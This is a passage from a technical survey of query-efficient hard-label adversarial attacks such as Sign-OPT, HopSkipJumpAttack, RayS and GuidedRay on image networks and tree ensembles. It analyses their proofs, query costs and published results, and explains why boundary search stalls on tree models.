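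- The noise in the gradient estimate has a symmetric distribution with a single peak. A single draw then gets the sign of each coordinate right more than half the time, so a majority vote over Q draws becomes more reliable as Q grows.

The step size has to be of order 1/(Q√(dT)) and ε of order 1/(dT). (The last line of the proof has d/T in place of √d/√T. This looks like a slip, since the stated step size leads to √d/√T.)

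More iterations shrink the first term but don't change the second. Each iteration draws 200 new vectors and discards the old ones, so the estimate in iteration 1,000 is as noisy as the one in iteration 1. In the proof, each iteration lowers g by an amount proportional to the step size times the gradient, minus a penalty for the coordinates where the vote gives the wrong sign. The penalty is also proportional to the step size, so summing over all T iterations and dividing by the total step size leaves it at order d/√Q. Only a larger Q reduces it, and halving it takes four times as many tests per iteration.

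At realistic settings, the second term is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. The O notation hides a factor of σ in that term. With MNIST's 784 features and Q = 200, d/√Q is about 55, so even without the other constants the bound allows a gradient of length 55σ, although the proof already assumes a length of at most σ. With 28 features, d/√Q is still about 2. Getting it below 1 on MNIST would take more than 600,000 tests per iteration.

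Cheng and colleagues also saw no sign of such a floor in their experiments, where Q affected how fast the attack converged but not the distortion it converged to. The second term is therefore probably a weakness of the proof more than of the attack. For tree ensembles, the smoothness assumption also fails, as it does for OPT.

### Results on image networks

The original experiments used 100 images per dataset and neural networks only. These are average ℓ2 distortions for untargeted attacks:

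| Dataset | Queries | OPT | Sign-OPT | Carlini & Wagner (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14,000 | 1.76 | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet | 160,000 | 4.27 | 1.21 | 1.51 |

On MNIST, Sign-OPT brought 94% of the images below a distortion of 1.5, while OPT did so for 36%. Sign-OPT reached an average distortion of 1.54 after 4,000 queries, lower than OPT's after 14,000. On ImageNet, Sign-OPT reached 2.99 after 30,000 queries, while OPT reached 4.27 after 160,000. So OPT needs at least 3.5 times as many queries as Sign-OPT to reach the same average distortion on MNIST, and at least 5 times as many on ImageNet. Cheng and colleagues report the largest reduction in queries for targeted attacks on MNIST, where Sign-OPT needed about 12,000 queries to match the white-box attack's average distortion and the other attacks needed more than 120,000.

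Sign-OPT achieves lower distortions than the white-box attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the white-box figures are a poor guide to how much further it could improve.

### Surrogates and momentum

Later attacks in this family, called ray-search attacks, also search over directions from the original input. Researchers have tested the recent ones below on image models but not on tree ensembles, so their gains may not carry over.

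Ma and colleagues rely less on random directions. They assume that the attacker has a surrogate, another network trained for a similar task, and can compute its gradients. The attacker finds the surrogate's boundary along θ and computes how the distance to it varies with θ. This gives a trial direction that is often much better than a random one.

The simpler attack, Prior-Sign-OPT, gives the surrogate's direction one sign test, like any other trial vector. This makes poor use of a good surrogate. Even if its direction matched the true gradient perfectly, it would be only one of Q equally weighted vectors, and the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient would be 1/√Q, or 0.14 for Q = 50.

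Prior-OPT fixes this by measuring distances again for a few directions. The attacker uses sign tests to combine the random vectors into one, measures the slope of g along that vector and along the surrogate's direction, and weights each by its slope, so a bad surrogate gets a small weight. With one surrogate, this adds two distance measurements per iteration, or around 24 queries.

The budgets were 1,000 to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and up to 20,000 for targeted ones. On the image network ResNet-101, one surrogate cut the average ℓ2 distortion after 2,000 queries from 21.2 to 7.1. After 10,000 queries, the distortion was 2.16 with one surrogate and 1.61 with five, compared with 4.75 for Sign-OPT. But the surrogate has to resemble the target. When a ResNet-50 was the surrogate for a Vision Transformer, which has a very different architecture, Prior-OPT ended at 5.20, worse than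 plain Sign-OPT's 4.57. An attack on a tree ensemble would face a similar mismatch, because the surrogate needs useful gradients and so can't be an ordinary tree ensemble.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, which appeared in December 2025, change the update instead. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a second vector m that accumulates past steps, as momentum methods do in ordinary optimisation. In each iteration the attacker

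1. mixes θ and m into a "lookahead" direction, which is a guess at where the search is heading;
2. runs the sign tests around the lookahead direction and combines them into one vector v;
3. measures the slope of g along v;
4. uses this slope to update θ, and a scaled-up version of it to update m.

The scaling corrects for the fact that v captures only part of the gradient. With 784 features and 200 tests, the factor is about 6. PARS-OPT adds surrogates to the same scheme. Xu and colleagues used budgets of 2,000 to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and up to 20,000 for targeted ones. These are the average ℓ2 distortions on ImageNet after 10,000 queries, untargeted:

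| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0 | 8.79 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 0 | 9.30 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT, smaller search space | 0 | 3.92 | 3.99 |
| Prior-OPT | 1 | 4.03 | 9.62 |
| PARS-OPT | 1 | 3.82 | 5.01 |
| Prior-OPT | 2 | 3.12 | 4.90 |
| PARS-OPT | 2 | 3.05 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone helped on the Swin Transformer but did slightly worse than Sign-OPT on Inception-v4. It did better in targeted attacks, where ARS-OPT reached 6.96 on the Swin Transformer after 20,000 queries, compared with 19.95 for Sign-OPT.

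Restricting the random vectors to a smaller space changed the untargeted results more than momentum did. The third row draws them from 9,408 dimensions, while an Inception-v4 input has 268,203. This works on photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to matter together. Adjacent columns in tabular data have no such relationship, so an attacker would need another way to reduce the space. Momentum doesn't depend on anything specific to images, so ARS-OPT should run on a tree ensemble unchanged.

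Xu and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their attack closes the gap to the minimum at a rate of O(1/T²), compared with O((ln T)/T) for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex. The value of a convex function at a midpoint is never above the average of its values at the two ends, but the one-split tree violates this. The vector (1, 1) lies halfway between (0.5, 0.25) and (1.5, 1.75), where g is 1.118 and 1.537, an average of 1.327, but g(1, 1) is 1.414. Other models have the same problem because g does not depend on the length of θ, and a smooth function with this property can only be convex where it is constant. The faster rate is a reason to try momentum, but it is not guaranteed for any real attack of this kind.

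### Better starting directions

Another branch of ray search deals with the ℓ∞ norm. If an attacker changes every feature by the same amount, they only have to choose whether to raise or lower each one. RayS, an attack from 2020, therefore searches only over directions made of +1s and −1s. It starts with all +1s, flips the signs of a block of features, keeps the flip if the boundary gets closer, and moves on to smaller and smaller blocks. ADBA, a later variant, uses the sign test to compare two flips, querying both at the current distance. If only one changes the label, the attacker keeps it. If both do, the attacker shortens the distance until the results differ or the search reaches a step limit.

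DPAttack, from Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026), starts this search from a better direction. It measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies within the image, generates noise with the same profile, and takes the sign of each pixel's change. This needs only the image, so it uses no queries. On a ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary along such a direction was 0.078, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.518 for RayS's all-ones direction. The attack then flips whole runs of pixels that share a sign, to avoid breaking up the initial pattern.

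The gain is largest when the query budget is small. Liu and colleagues tested budgets from 5 to 5,000 queries on 200 images and counted an attack as successful if it changed no pixel by more than 0.05. After 50 queries, the version that picks its own block size succeeded on 55.0% of the images and ADBA on 22.5%. After 1,000 queries the rates were 97.5% and 93.5%, and by 5,000 both attacks succeeded on every image. Tables of patient records or credit applications have no spatial frequencies, so this starting direction has no direct equivalent there.

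*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) deals with targeted attacks, where even finding a direction that reaches the required class can take thousands of queries. The attacker starts from a known example of the target class, alters it with noise, rotation, cropping or a change of colour, and keeps only the signs of its differences from the original input. The attacker then queries a single point along the resulting direction, at the same ℓ2 distance as the altered example. As with Sign-OPT's test, a success proves that the direction works, but a direction that fails might still work at another distance. Between 38% and 47% of directions from unaltered examples passed, depending on the dataset. Once a direction passes, the attacker refines it with RayS.

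With 5,000 queries and a limit of 0.03 per pixel, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 69.5% for the best earlier attack in the comparison and 8.0% for Sign-OPT. On ImageNet, with a looser limit of 0.2, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2%, the best earlier attack on 35.5% and Sign-OPT on 6.1%. Sign-OPT's low success rates are partly due to the norm, since Liu and colleagues note that attacks which estimate a gradient perform particularly poorly under ℓ∞. GuidedRay also led at every smaller budget Yuan and colleagues tested, down to 500 queries.

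The advantage mostly disappears when any wrong class will do. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% of images after 5,000 queries and RayS on 93.4%. In a two-class tabular model, the only wrong class is also the only possible target. An attacker could still start from a known record of the other class and check it with one query. Of the four alterations, only noise applies to tabular data, because a row of a table can't be rotated, cropped or recoloured.

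## How HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the boundary's direction

HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) works from a point on the decision boundary and estimates which direction is perpendicular to the boundary there. The attacker steps in that direction, further into the region with a wrong label, and then moves back towards the original input until they reach the boundary again, ideally at a closer point. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed it to make use of the failed probes that the Boundary Attack mostly discards. (This is a different Chen from the lead author of the paper on verifying trees.)

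### The loop

The attacker first needs a point with a wrong label. In an untargeted attack, they blend the original with uniform random noise and raise the share of noise until the label changes. In a targeted attack, they start from a known example of the target class. Iteration t then goes as follows:

1. Run a binary search on the line between the current point and the original x₀. Stop when the interval is short enough and keep the end with the wrong label, $x_t$.
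2. Draw $B_t$ random unit vectors $u_b$ and query $x_t + \delta u_b$ for each, where δ is a small probe radius. Record $\varphi_b = +1$ if the label is wrong and −1 if it is the original one. Then compute

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{B_t - 1}\sum_{b=1}^{B_t} (\varphi_b - \bar{\varphi})\, u_b$$

   where $\bar{\varphi}$ is the mean of the recorded labels.
3. Scale $\hat{v}$ to length 1 and step along it from $x_t$ by $\xi = \|x_t - x_0\|_2/\sqrt{t}$. If the new point has the original label, halve ξ and try again until the label is wrong.
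4. Go back to step 1 from the new point. When the queries run out, finish with one more binary search.

The average adds the directions of probes that get a wrong label and subtracts those of probes that keep the original label, so $\hat{v}$ points roughly straight into the wrong-label region. A step along $\hat{v}$ usually takes the attacker further from the original, x₀. Any reduction in distance comes from then moving back towards x₀, because the line from the new point to x₀ crosses the boundary in a different place.

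In the tree with one split, where the label changes at x₁ ≥ 1, the perpendicular direction is (1, 0). Suppose the attacker starts at (1, 1) and the estimate is exact:

| Iteration | Step ξ | Point after the step | Back on the boundary | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | (1, 1) | 1.414 |
| 1 | 1.414 | (2.414, 1) | (1, 0.414) | 1.082 |
| 2 | 0.765 | (1.765, 0.414) | (1, 0.235) | 1.027 |
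| 3 | 0.593 | (1.593, 0.235) | (1, 0.147) | 1.011 |

The minimum r* is 1. Every step ends at a point with a wrong label, so the attacker never has to halve ξ. With an exact direction and a flat boundary, a longer step is always better, so shrinking ξ only slows the attack. It helps when the boundary curves or the estimate is noisy.

### The ℓ∞ version

To minimise ℓ∞ distortion, the attacker replaces each coordinate of $\hat{v}$ with its sign, so the step changes every feature by the same amount. The way back also changes. Instead of moving along a straight line, the attacker limits the change to each feature to at most c:

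$$x_i \;\to\; \min\{\max\{x_i,\ x_{0,i} - c\},\ x_{0,i} + c\}$$

and runs the binary search over c. This reduces the largest changes first and leaves the small ones alone. If the attacker is at (1, 2) in the one-split tree, moving straight towards x₀ would lower x₁ and lose the wrong label at once. The ℓ∞ search instead lowers x₂ from 2 to 1 and stops at (1, 1), where the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the minimum.

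(Anyone who implements the attack from the paper should watch for two slips. The printed formula for this limit has its terms mixed up. The symbol α is also the weight on the original input in the update rule but the weight on the perturbed point in the binary search.)

### Probe radius and tolerance

The binary search never ends exactly on the boundary. If $x_t$ lies too far inside the wrong-label region relative to the probe radius, nearly every probe has a wrong label and the attacker learns little. If the radius is too large, the boundary may curve within it. Chen and colleagues therefore set both the radius and the search tolerance according to the number of features, $d$. The radius is the current distance, measured before the binary search, divided by $d$. The tolerance, as a fraction of the range searched, is $d^{-3/2}$ for ℓ2 and $d^{-2}$ for ℓ∞.

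| | 28 features | 784 features |
|---|---|---|
| Radius, as a share of the distance | 0.036 | 0.0013 |
| ℓ2 tolerance | 0.0067 | 0.000046 |
| Halvings, ℓ2 | 8 | 15 |
| ℓ∞ tolerance | 0.0013 | 0.0000016 |
| Halvings, ℓ∞ | 10 | 20 |

A random unit vector has a component of about 1/√d along any given direction, so a probe of radius δ typically moves δ/√d towards or away from the boundary. For ℓ2, δ is the distance divided by d, so this movement is $d^{-3/2}$ times the distance, which equals the tolerance. $x_t$ is therefore at most one typical probe movement from the boundary, and even at that limit, about 16% of the probes still return the original label if the boundary is flat.

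Subtracting the mean label helps with such lopsided batches. In this worst case, with many features, 100 probes estimate the direction about as well as 69 probes from a point exactly on the boundary if the attacker subtracts the mean, and about as well as 37 if they don't.

Chen and colleagues tested these choices on a CIFAR-10 network, where they could compare the estimate with the true gradient. They tried five radii, from a hundredth of their chosen radius to a hundred times it, and the chosen radius gave the best average match. Subtracting the mean helped most when the radius was badly chosen. However, the formula for the radius in this test has an extra factor of 10, so it's unclear whether the test supports the radius in the algorithm or one ten times larger.

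### What the theorems cover

The theory uses a function S, the best score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class, which is zero on the boundary. The attacker never sees S, only its sign. Chen and colleagues assume that the gradient of S changes at a rate of at most L. Let κ be L divided by the length of this gradient at $x_t$, and let ω be the angle between the gradient and the average estimate over all possible draws. For a point exactly on the boundary, they prove that

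$$\cos\omega \ge 1 - \frac{9}{8}\,(\kappa\,\delta\,d)^2$$

The proof splits the sphere of probes into two caps and a thin band between them. In the caps, the slope of S determines the label. Curvature can change labels only in the band, and the band gets thinner as δ shrinks, so the bias disappears in the limit.

The attack never gets near that limit, because it sets δ to D/d, where D is the distance, and D can't fall below r*. Substituting D/d for δ cancels d and leaves a bound of 1 − (9/8)(κD)². This bound doesn't get worse with more features, but it is only useful if κD is below about 0.94.

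A second theorem covers the variance, the noise from using a finite batch. Subtracting the mean reduces the variance whenever the mean label is further from zero than roughly 1/√B, where B is the batch size. For a batch of 100, that is a split more uneven than about 55 to 45. With labels of ±1 and a large batch, the subtraction cuts the variance by a fraction of about $m^2$, where m is the expected label. The printed theorem gives a reduction four times as large, which would make the variance negative for very uneven batches. The extra factor of four apparently arises because the proof codes the labels as 0 and 1.

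The third result is about convergence, and it assumes that the attacker knows the exact gradient. If the step is $D\,t^{-q}$ with q between ½ and 1, then

$$1 - \cos\angle\big(x_t - x_0,\ \nabla S(x_t)\big) \le c\,t^{q-1}$$

for some constant c. The line from the original to $x_t$ therefore ends up perpendicular to the boundary. This is true of the nearest adversarial example if the boundary is smooth there, but it can also be true of points much further away.

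HSJA uses q = ½, which is just outside the permitted range. The proof requires the squares of the relative step sizes to have a finite sum, but with q = ½ they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. The proof also relies on the terms of a convergent sum falling faster than 1/t, which isn't true in general, so strictly it gives the rate for infinitely many iterations and not for every one. In tests on CIFAR-10, a step that shrinks with √t did better than one that shrinks with t or doesn't shrink at all, and steps of a constant length did worst. The √t rule therefore seems sound in practice.

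For a tree ensemble, S is constant inside each leaf box and jumps between boxes, so none of these theorems applies directly. The estimate still makes sense as long as the region sampled by the probes contains only a single flat face of the boundary.

### The cost of more features

This estimate is most accurate when the boundary is flat, because there is no curvature to bias it. Its accuracy then depends only on the batch size B and the number of features d.

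Split each probe vector u into its component β along the true perpendicular direction and a sideways remainder. On a flat boundary the label is the sign of β, so multiplying u by its label turns β into |β|. The useful components all add up, and their average is about √(2/(πd)), or 0.80/√d. The sideways remainders point in random directions and partly cancel. Each has a squared length of (d−1)/d on average, so the mean of B of them has a squared length of about (d−1)/(dB). The cosine between the estimate and the true direction is therefore

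$$\cos \approx \frac{0.80}{\sqrt{0.64 + (d-1)/B}}$$

| Probes B | 28 features | 784 features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 632 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

With 200 probes, the estimate is nearly right for the 28 features of HIGGS (cosine similarity 0.91 with the true direction) but mostly noise for the 784 pixels of MNIST (0.37). Reaching 0.91 on MNIST would take about 5,800 probes. This requirement isn't specific to trees, and it applies to Sign-OPT too, which also averages random vectors with a sign attached to each. For 200 perpendicular probes on MNIST, the formula from Ma and colleagues gives 0.40, close to the 0.37 for independent ones.

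Chen and colleagues say that their tolerance makes the number of queries depend logarithmically on dimension. That is true of the binary search, which needs only seven more halvings at 784 features than at 28, but the number of probes needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to d. Their results agree with this, since HSJA had still not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries, which they suggest is partly due to the input dimension.

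A noisy direction can even increase the distance. Take the one-split tree again, add features that it ignores, and use the typical cosine for each batch. If the attacker is a sideways distance s from the nearest boundary point, a step of length ξ with cosine γ changes it to s′, where

$$s'^2 = \frac{s^2 + (1-\gamma^2)\,\xi^2}{(1+\gamma\xi)^2}$$

and the new distance from the original is √(1 + s′²). With batches of 100√t probes, this gives

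| After iteration | Exact direction | 28 features | 784 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1.414 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.082 | 1.16 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.027 | 1.08 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 1.002 | 1.02 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.01 | 1.21 |

With 784 features, the first step increases the distance, which falls below its starting value only after the fifth iteration. HSJA allows this because it accepts any step that ends at a wrong label, without comparing distances. The main reason to shrink the step over time is that a long step along a noisy direction adds more sideways error than it removes.

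An attacker can reduce d by searching in a smaller space. In *Hard-label Manifolds*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2021) shrank the images in which the attacks search, so that each random value changes a group of neighbouring pixels together. Against networks trained to resist attacks, this improved query efficiency by up to 28% for HSJA and up to 76% for Sign-OPT. The formula roughly explains why. Halving the height and width of an MNIST image leaves 196 values, and the direction estimated from 200 probes then has a cosine of about 0.63 with the best direction in the smaller space. However, the smaller space may not contain the best direction overall.

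### Where the queries go

In all their experiments, Chen and colleagues start with 100 probes and use 100√t in iteration t. Forty iterations then take about 17,000 probes, with 632 in the last one. With 784 features, the rest of each iteration takes 15 halvings and usually one or two queries to choose the step, which adds fewer than 700 queries over the 40 iterations.

On MNIST, a budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows about 5 iterations, 5,000 about 16 and 20,000 about 43. Growing batches make sense for noise of this kind because almost any rough direction helps early on, while near the minimum the attacker needs a more accurate one to make progress.

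The probes in an iteration don't depend on each other, so the attacker can send them as one batch. On MNIST, this leaves about 17 queries per iteration that depend on earlier answers, compared with about 60 in Sign-OPT's line search. HSJA can therefore take less time than Sign-OPT for the same number of queries.

Researchers do not always follow this schedule. Rajhans and Khawarev ran HSJA for 8 iterations with 20 gradient samples, or 160 probes if the batch stays fixed and about 330 if it grows with √t. The standard schedule would use about 1,630. With the 48 features of their phishing data, a batch of 20 gives a cosine of about 0.46 on a flat boundary, compared with 0.76 for a batch of 100. The full attack may well succeed against a model that withstands such a short run.

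### Results on image networks

Chen and colleagues compared HSJA with the Boundary Attack and OPT on 1,000 test images per dataset, or 100 for ImageNet. These are median ℓ2 distortions for untargeted attacks, with a ResNet as the target on the last two datasets:

| Dataset | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 6.14 | 6.79 | 2.46 |
| MNIST | 5,000 | 5.45 | 3.76 | 1.67 |
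| MNIST | 20,000 | 1.50 | 2.07 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| ImageNet | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

HSJA also had the smallest median in every other tabulated setting, including targeted and ℓ∞ attacks. Its lead was largest at small query budgets, and the Boundary Attack had almost caught up after 20,000 queries on MNIST. Under ℓ∞, which the Boundary Attack was not designed to minimise, the gap stayed wide, at 0.136 for HSJA against 0.243 for the Boundary Attack on the same network.

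Targeted attacks on large images still needed many queries. On ImageNet, the median perturbation was 10.95 after 20,000 queries, compared with 0.96 for the white-box Carlini & Wagner attack. Chen and colleagues think that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class may trap the attack in a poor local minimum.

Hiding a network's gradients gave little protection against HSJA. Against defensive distillation on MNIST, it succeeded on 86% of images within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 after 1,000 queries, and on 99% after 50,000. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, it succeeded on only 11.0% with 50,000 queries, but a standard white-box attack succeeded on only 7.4%. A defence that takes a majority vote over randomly shifted copies of the input made labels near the boundary unreliable, and the binary search worked properly only after Chen and colleagues loosened its tolerance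 to 0.01. HSJA also worked on a random forest, which has no gradients.

### Sign-OPT against HSJA

Cheng and colleagues compared the two attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ2. They found that the attacks used similar numbers of queries and that Sign-OPT sometimes reached a lower final distortion. HSJA was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up.

The published distortions don't show which attack is better. Sign-OPT's average on CIFAR-10 after 12,000 queries and HSJA's median after 20,000 are both 0.13, but the attacks were tested on different networks, and an average is not comparable with a median.

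Cheng and colleagues explain their result by variance. HSJA uses a one-point estimate, with one function value per random vector, while Sign-OPT compares two values, g(θ + εu) and g(θ). In ordinary optimisation, a one-point estimate multiplies u by f(x + δu)/δ, so the whole value of f contributes to the noise, which grows rapidly as δ shrinks. A two-point estimate avoids this by subtracting f(x) first.

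This argument doesn't carry over well to HSJA. HSJA probes around a point on the boundary, where S is zero, so it doesn't need to subtract the value of S at that point. It also uses only the label, ±1, and never divides by δ, so each term in the average has length 1, or less than 2 after subtracting the mean label, however small the radius. Subtracting the mean label corrects for a point that is slightly off the boundary, as the second value does in a two-point estimate. On a flat boundary, both attacks average random vectors using one bit per vector, and the same number of queries gives about the same accuracy.

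HSJA's batches grow while Sign-OPT's stay at 200, so HSJA has the less noisy estimate from about the fifth iteration onwards, even though this is when Sign-OPT is supposed to catch up.

Other differences between the two algorithms are a more likely explanation. HSJA's first iterations take little more than 100 queries each, compared with about 260 for Sign-OPT, which also measures 100 starting directions. That would explain HSJA's early lead. Later, Sign-OPT's line search keeps only steps that reduce the distance, while HSJA also accepts steps that increase it. Neither paper tests this explanation. An attacker could easily test it by adding a distance check to HSJA, which would take a few more queries per iteration.

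HSJA has a convergence rate only for an attacker who knows the exact gradient, though Cheng and colleagues say it has none. Sign-OPT's theorem covers its label-only estimate but guarantees nothing at realistic settings.

### Later attacks that estimate the perpendicular direction

Several later attacks keep HSJA's estimate but use it differently. According to Liu and colleagues, this family of attacks typically needs many queries, because each new boundary point requires a new batch of probes.

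*GeoDA* (2020) assumes that the boundary is flat near the original input. The attacker draws Gaussian probes around a boundary point and can choose their covariance to sample more heavily in directions that seem promising in advance.

*CGBA* (2023) replaces HSJA's step with a search along a semicircle. The semicircle has the original and the current boundary point at its ends and lies in the plane that contains them and the estimated perpendicular direction. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) explains that lines from any point on a semicircle to its two ends meet at a right angle. If the boundary is flat, the shortest line from the original to the boundary in that plane also meets it at a right angle, so the closest boundary point must lie on the semicircle, and the attacker can find it by binary search.

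In the one-split tree, the semicircle from (1, 1) to (0, 0) passes through (1, 0). With an exact direction, the attacker reaches r* = 1 in one iteration, while HSJA is still at 1.082. The semicircular search is also less affected by noise, because every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the starting point is. With 784 features and a first batch of 100 probes, the typical distance falls from 1.41 to 1.39, whereas HSJA's rises to 1.57. The search works best when the boundary curves little or moderately, and a variant, CGBA-H, handles stronger curvature.

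SurFree searches along a similar semicircle but picks the plane at random, so it uses no queries to estimate the perpendicular direction. Mahmood and Rathbun say it can create an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer. HSJA's standard schedule would use up 500 queries in three iterations.

*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) combines the current direction from the original input with the estimated direction perpendicular to the boundary, using a weight k. As k grows from zero, the boundary first gets closer and then moves away again. The attacker uses binary search to find the k at which the distance returns to its starting value, then uses two thirds of that k. The two-thirds rule is empirical. On a flat boundary with an exact estimate, the attacker should turn all the way to the perpendicular direction, so the rule presumably allows for curvature and noise. The attack also tries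 to detect and escape local minima. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier attacks on most of their datasets and networks, and Liu and colleagues credit TtBA with superior efficiency among attacks of this type.

In *ADBA*, the same group, Wang, Zuo and colleagues, compare pairs of directions instead of estimating a perpendicular. They estimate that each comparison takes four queries on average. Each attempt at a comparison uses two queries. If the boundary distances are independent and the attacker tests at their median, half of the attempts settle the comparison, so it takes two attempts on average. HSJA's first batch of 100 probes would be enough for 25 such comparisons.

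The most recent attack of this type, from *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), reduces the number of dimensions instead. The attacker draws random vectors in the compressed space of an image generator, turns each one into a change to the image, and queries the result. The estimate is still an average of random vectors weighted by ±1, but d is now the number of dimensions in the compressed space. To do the same with tabular data, an attacker would need a generator trained on similar records.

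## Why boundary search gets stuck on trees

OPT, Sign-OPT and HSJA all improve an adversarial example by changing it a little at a time. On a tree ensemble, they often get stuck at a point that no small change improves, even though an adversarial example much closer to the original input exists. The shape of the boundary is the main cause, but the shortcuts that save queries make the problem worse.

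### Faces, corners and staircases

A tree ensemble's label can change only where a feature crosses a threshold. Each piece of the decision boundary is therefore a flat face on which one feature equals one threshold, and faces for different features meet at right angles.

In the middle of a face, the label depends on a single feature. From a large enough batch of probes around such a point, an attacker running HSJA can tell which feature it is and which way to move it. The attacker learns nothing about the other features, or about a better box beyond the probe radius.

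Corners are harder to probe. Suppose the current point is at a corner where k features must all stay on one side of their thresholds to keep the wrong label. A random probe moves each feature the right way half the time, so only one probe in 2ᵏ keeps the wrong label. With k = 7, a batch of 100 probes has a 46% chance of containing none that keep it, in which case the attacker gets no direction from the batch.

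Such corners can involve many features. Zhang and colleagues counted the trees that had a leaf edge at the current point while their white-box attack ran. They found an average of 13.5 trees on a HIGGS model with 28 features and 124.7 on an MNIST model. The label need not change across every edge, but if it changed across 13 of them, each in a different feature, only about one random probe in 8,000 would keep the wrong label.

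Trees also approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase, which adds local minima. Take x₀ = (0, 0) and the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.707. A staircase with steps 0.1 wide has nine corners between the axes that point towards x₀, from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), and g has a local minimum at each of them. If an attacker at (0.4, 0.6) turns towards (0.5, 0.5), g rises from 0.721 to 0.781 over the first 6° and only then falls to 0.707, but OPT's probes turn the direction by only about 0.3°.

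With steps a tenth as wide, the turn is only about 0.6°, so the probes start to reach across the steps and the staircase behaves more like the line. Threshold spacing therefore matters, and it varies a lot between models. The HIGGS model that Zhang and colleagues attacked has 300 trees of depth 8, which gives up to 76,500 thresholds, or about 2,700 per feature. If these were all distinct and evenly spread between 0 and 1, they would be 0.0004 apart. On the same assumption, the thresholds of the diabetes model, which has 20 trees of depth 5 and 8 features, would be about 0.013 apart.

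Wide spacing also leaves large leaf boxes, and Zhang and colleagues call their constant predictions the major difficulty in attacking tree ensembles.

### A closer box off to the side

A search can also miss an entire region of the wrong class. Suppose x₀ = (0, 0) and the label changes in two regions, the square where x₁ and x₂ are both above 1 and at most 2, and the half-plane where x₁ is above 3. A single tree with five splits can produce these labels.

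| Angle from the x₁ axis | g | Where the label first changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | the face x₁ = 3 |
| 20° | 3.19 | the face x₁ = 3 |
| 26.6° (slope 1/2) | 3.35 | the face x₁ = 3, just after missing the box |
| 27° | 2.20 | the bottom of the box |
| 45° | 1.41 | the corner (1, 1) |
| 60° | 2.00 | the left side of the box |
| 63.4° (slope 2) | 6.71 | the face x₁ = 3, just after missing the box |

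As the direction turns upwards from the axis, g rises slowly to 3.35. Just past slope 1/2, the ray hits the corner of the box at (2, 1), and g drops to √5 ≈ 2.24. The minimum of g is r* = √2 ≈ 1.41, at 45°.

An attacker who starts at 20° finds that turning towards the axis shortens the distance, so they keep turning that way and end at 0° with a distortion of 3, which is 2.1 times r*. To find the box from there with OPT's usual probe, the attacker would need to draw a random Gaussian entry of about 100, when typical entries are around 1.

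Larger probes would not help, because both OPT and Sign-OPT start from the old distance when they test a new direction. The far corner of the box is only 2.83 from x₀. An attacker at 0° who uses Sign-OPT's test on the 45° direction queries the point at distance 3, which lies beyond the box and has the original label. The attacker concludes that 45° is worse, although its boundary is less than half as far away. With OPT's local search, the attacker increases the distance from 3 by 1% at a time and, after 35 steps, measures 4.24 instead of 1.41.

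The same thing happens to an attacker who starts above the box. At 70° the boundary is at 8.77, and it gets closer as the direction turns towards the axis. At 63° the true value of g falls to 2.20, but the local search starts near 6.7 and finds the face x₁ = 3 at 6.61. The attacker follows this face down to 0°, past every direction that hits the box, and again ends at 3. Only starting directions between 26.6° and 63.4° lead to the box, and only if the coarse search doesn't step over it.

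Sign-OPT's shortcut for comparing starting directions can also discard the best one. If the shortest boundary distance found so far is 3.2, the attacker tests the 45° direction at that distance, at the point (2.26, 2.26). The model returns the original label, so the attacker discards the direction without measuring its distance to the boundary.

HSJA is more likely to find the box by luck because it runs a new binary search along the whole line to x₀ in every iteration. If the attacker starts from (3.5, 3.5), the midpoint (1.75, 1.75) is inside the box, and the search ends at (1, 1). If the attacker starts from (5, 5), on the same ray, the midpoint (2.5, 2.5) is in the gap between the box and the face, and the search ends at (3, 3).

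From (3, 3), the direction perpendicular to the boundary is (1, 0). HSJA's first step takes the attacker to (7.24, 3), and the line back to x₀ passes below the box and meets the boundary at (3, 1.24). Further iterations bring the attacker towards (3, 0). If the model had 26 more features that it ignored, the probe radius at (3, 1.24) would be about 0.12, so none of the probes could reach the box, which would be 1.0 away.

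### Is the boundary distance continuous?

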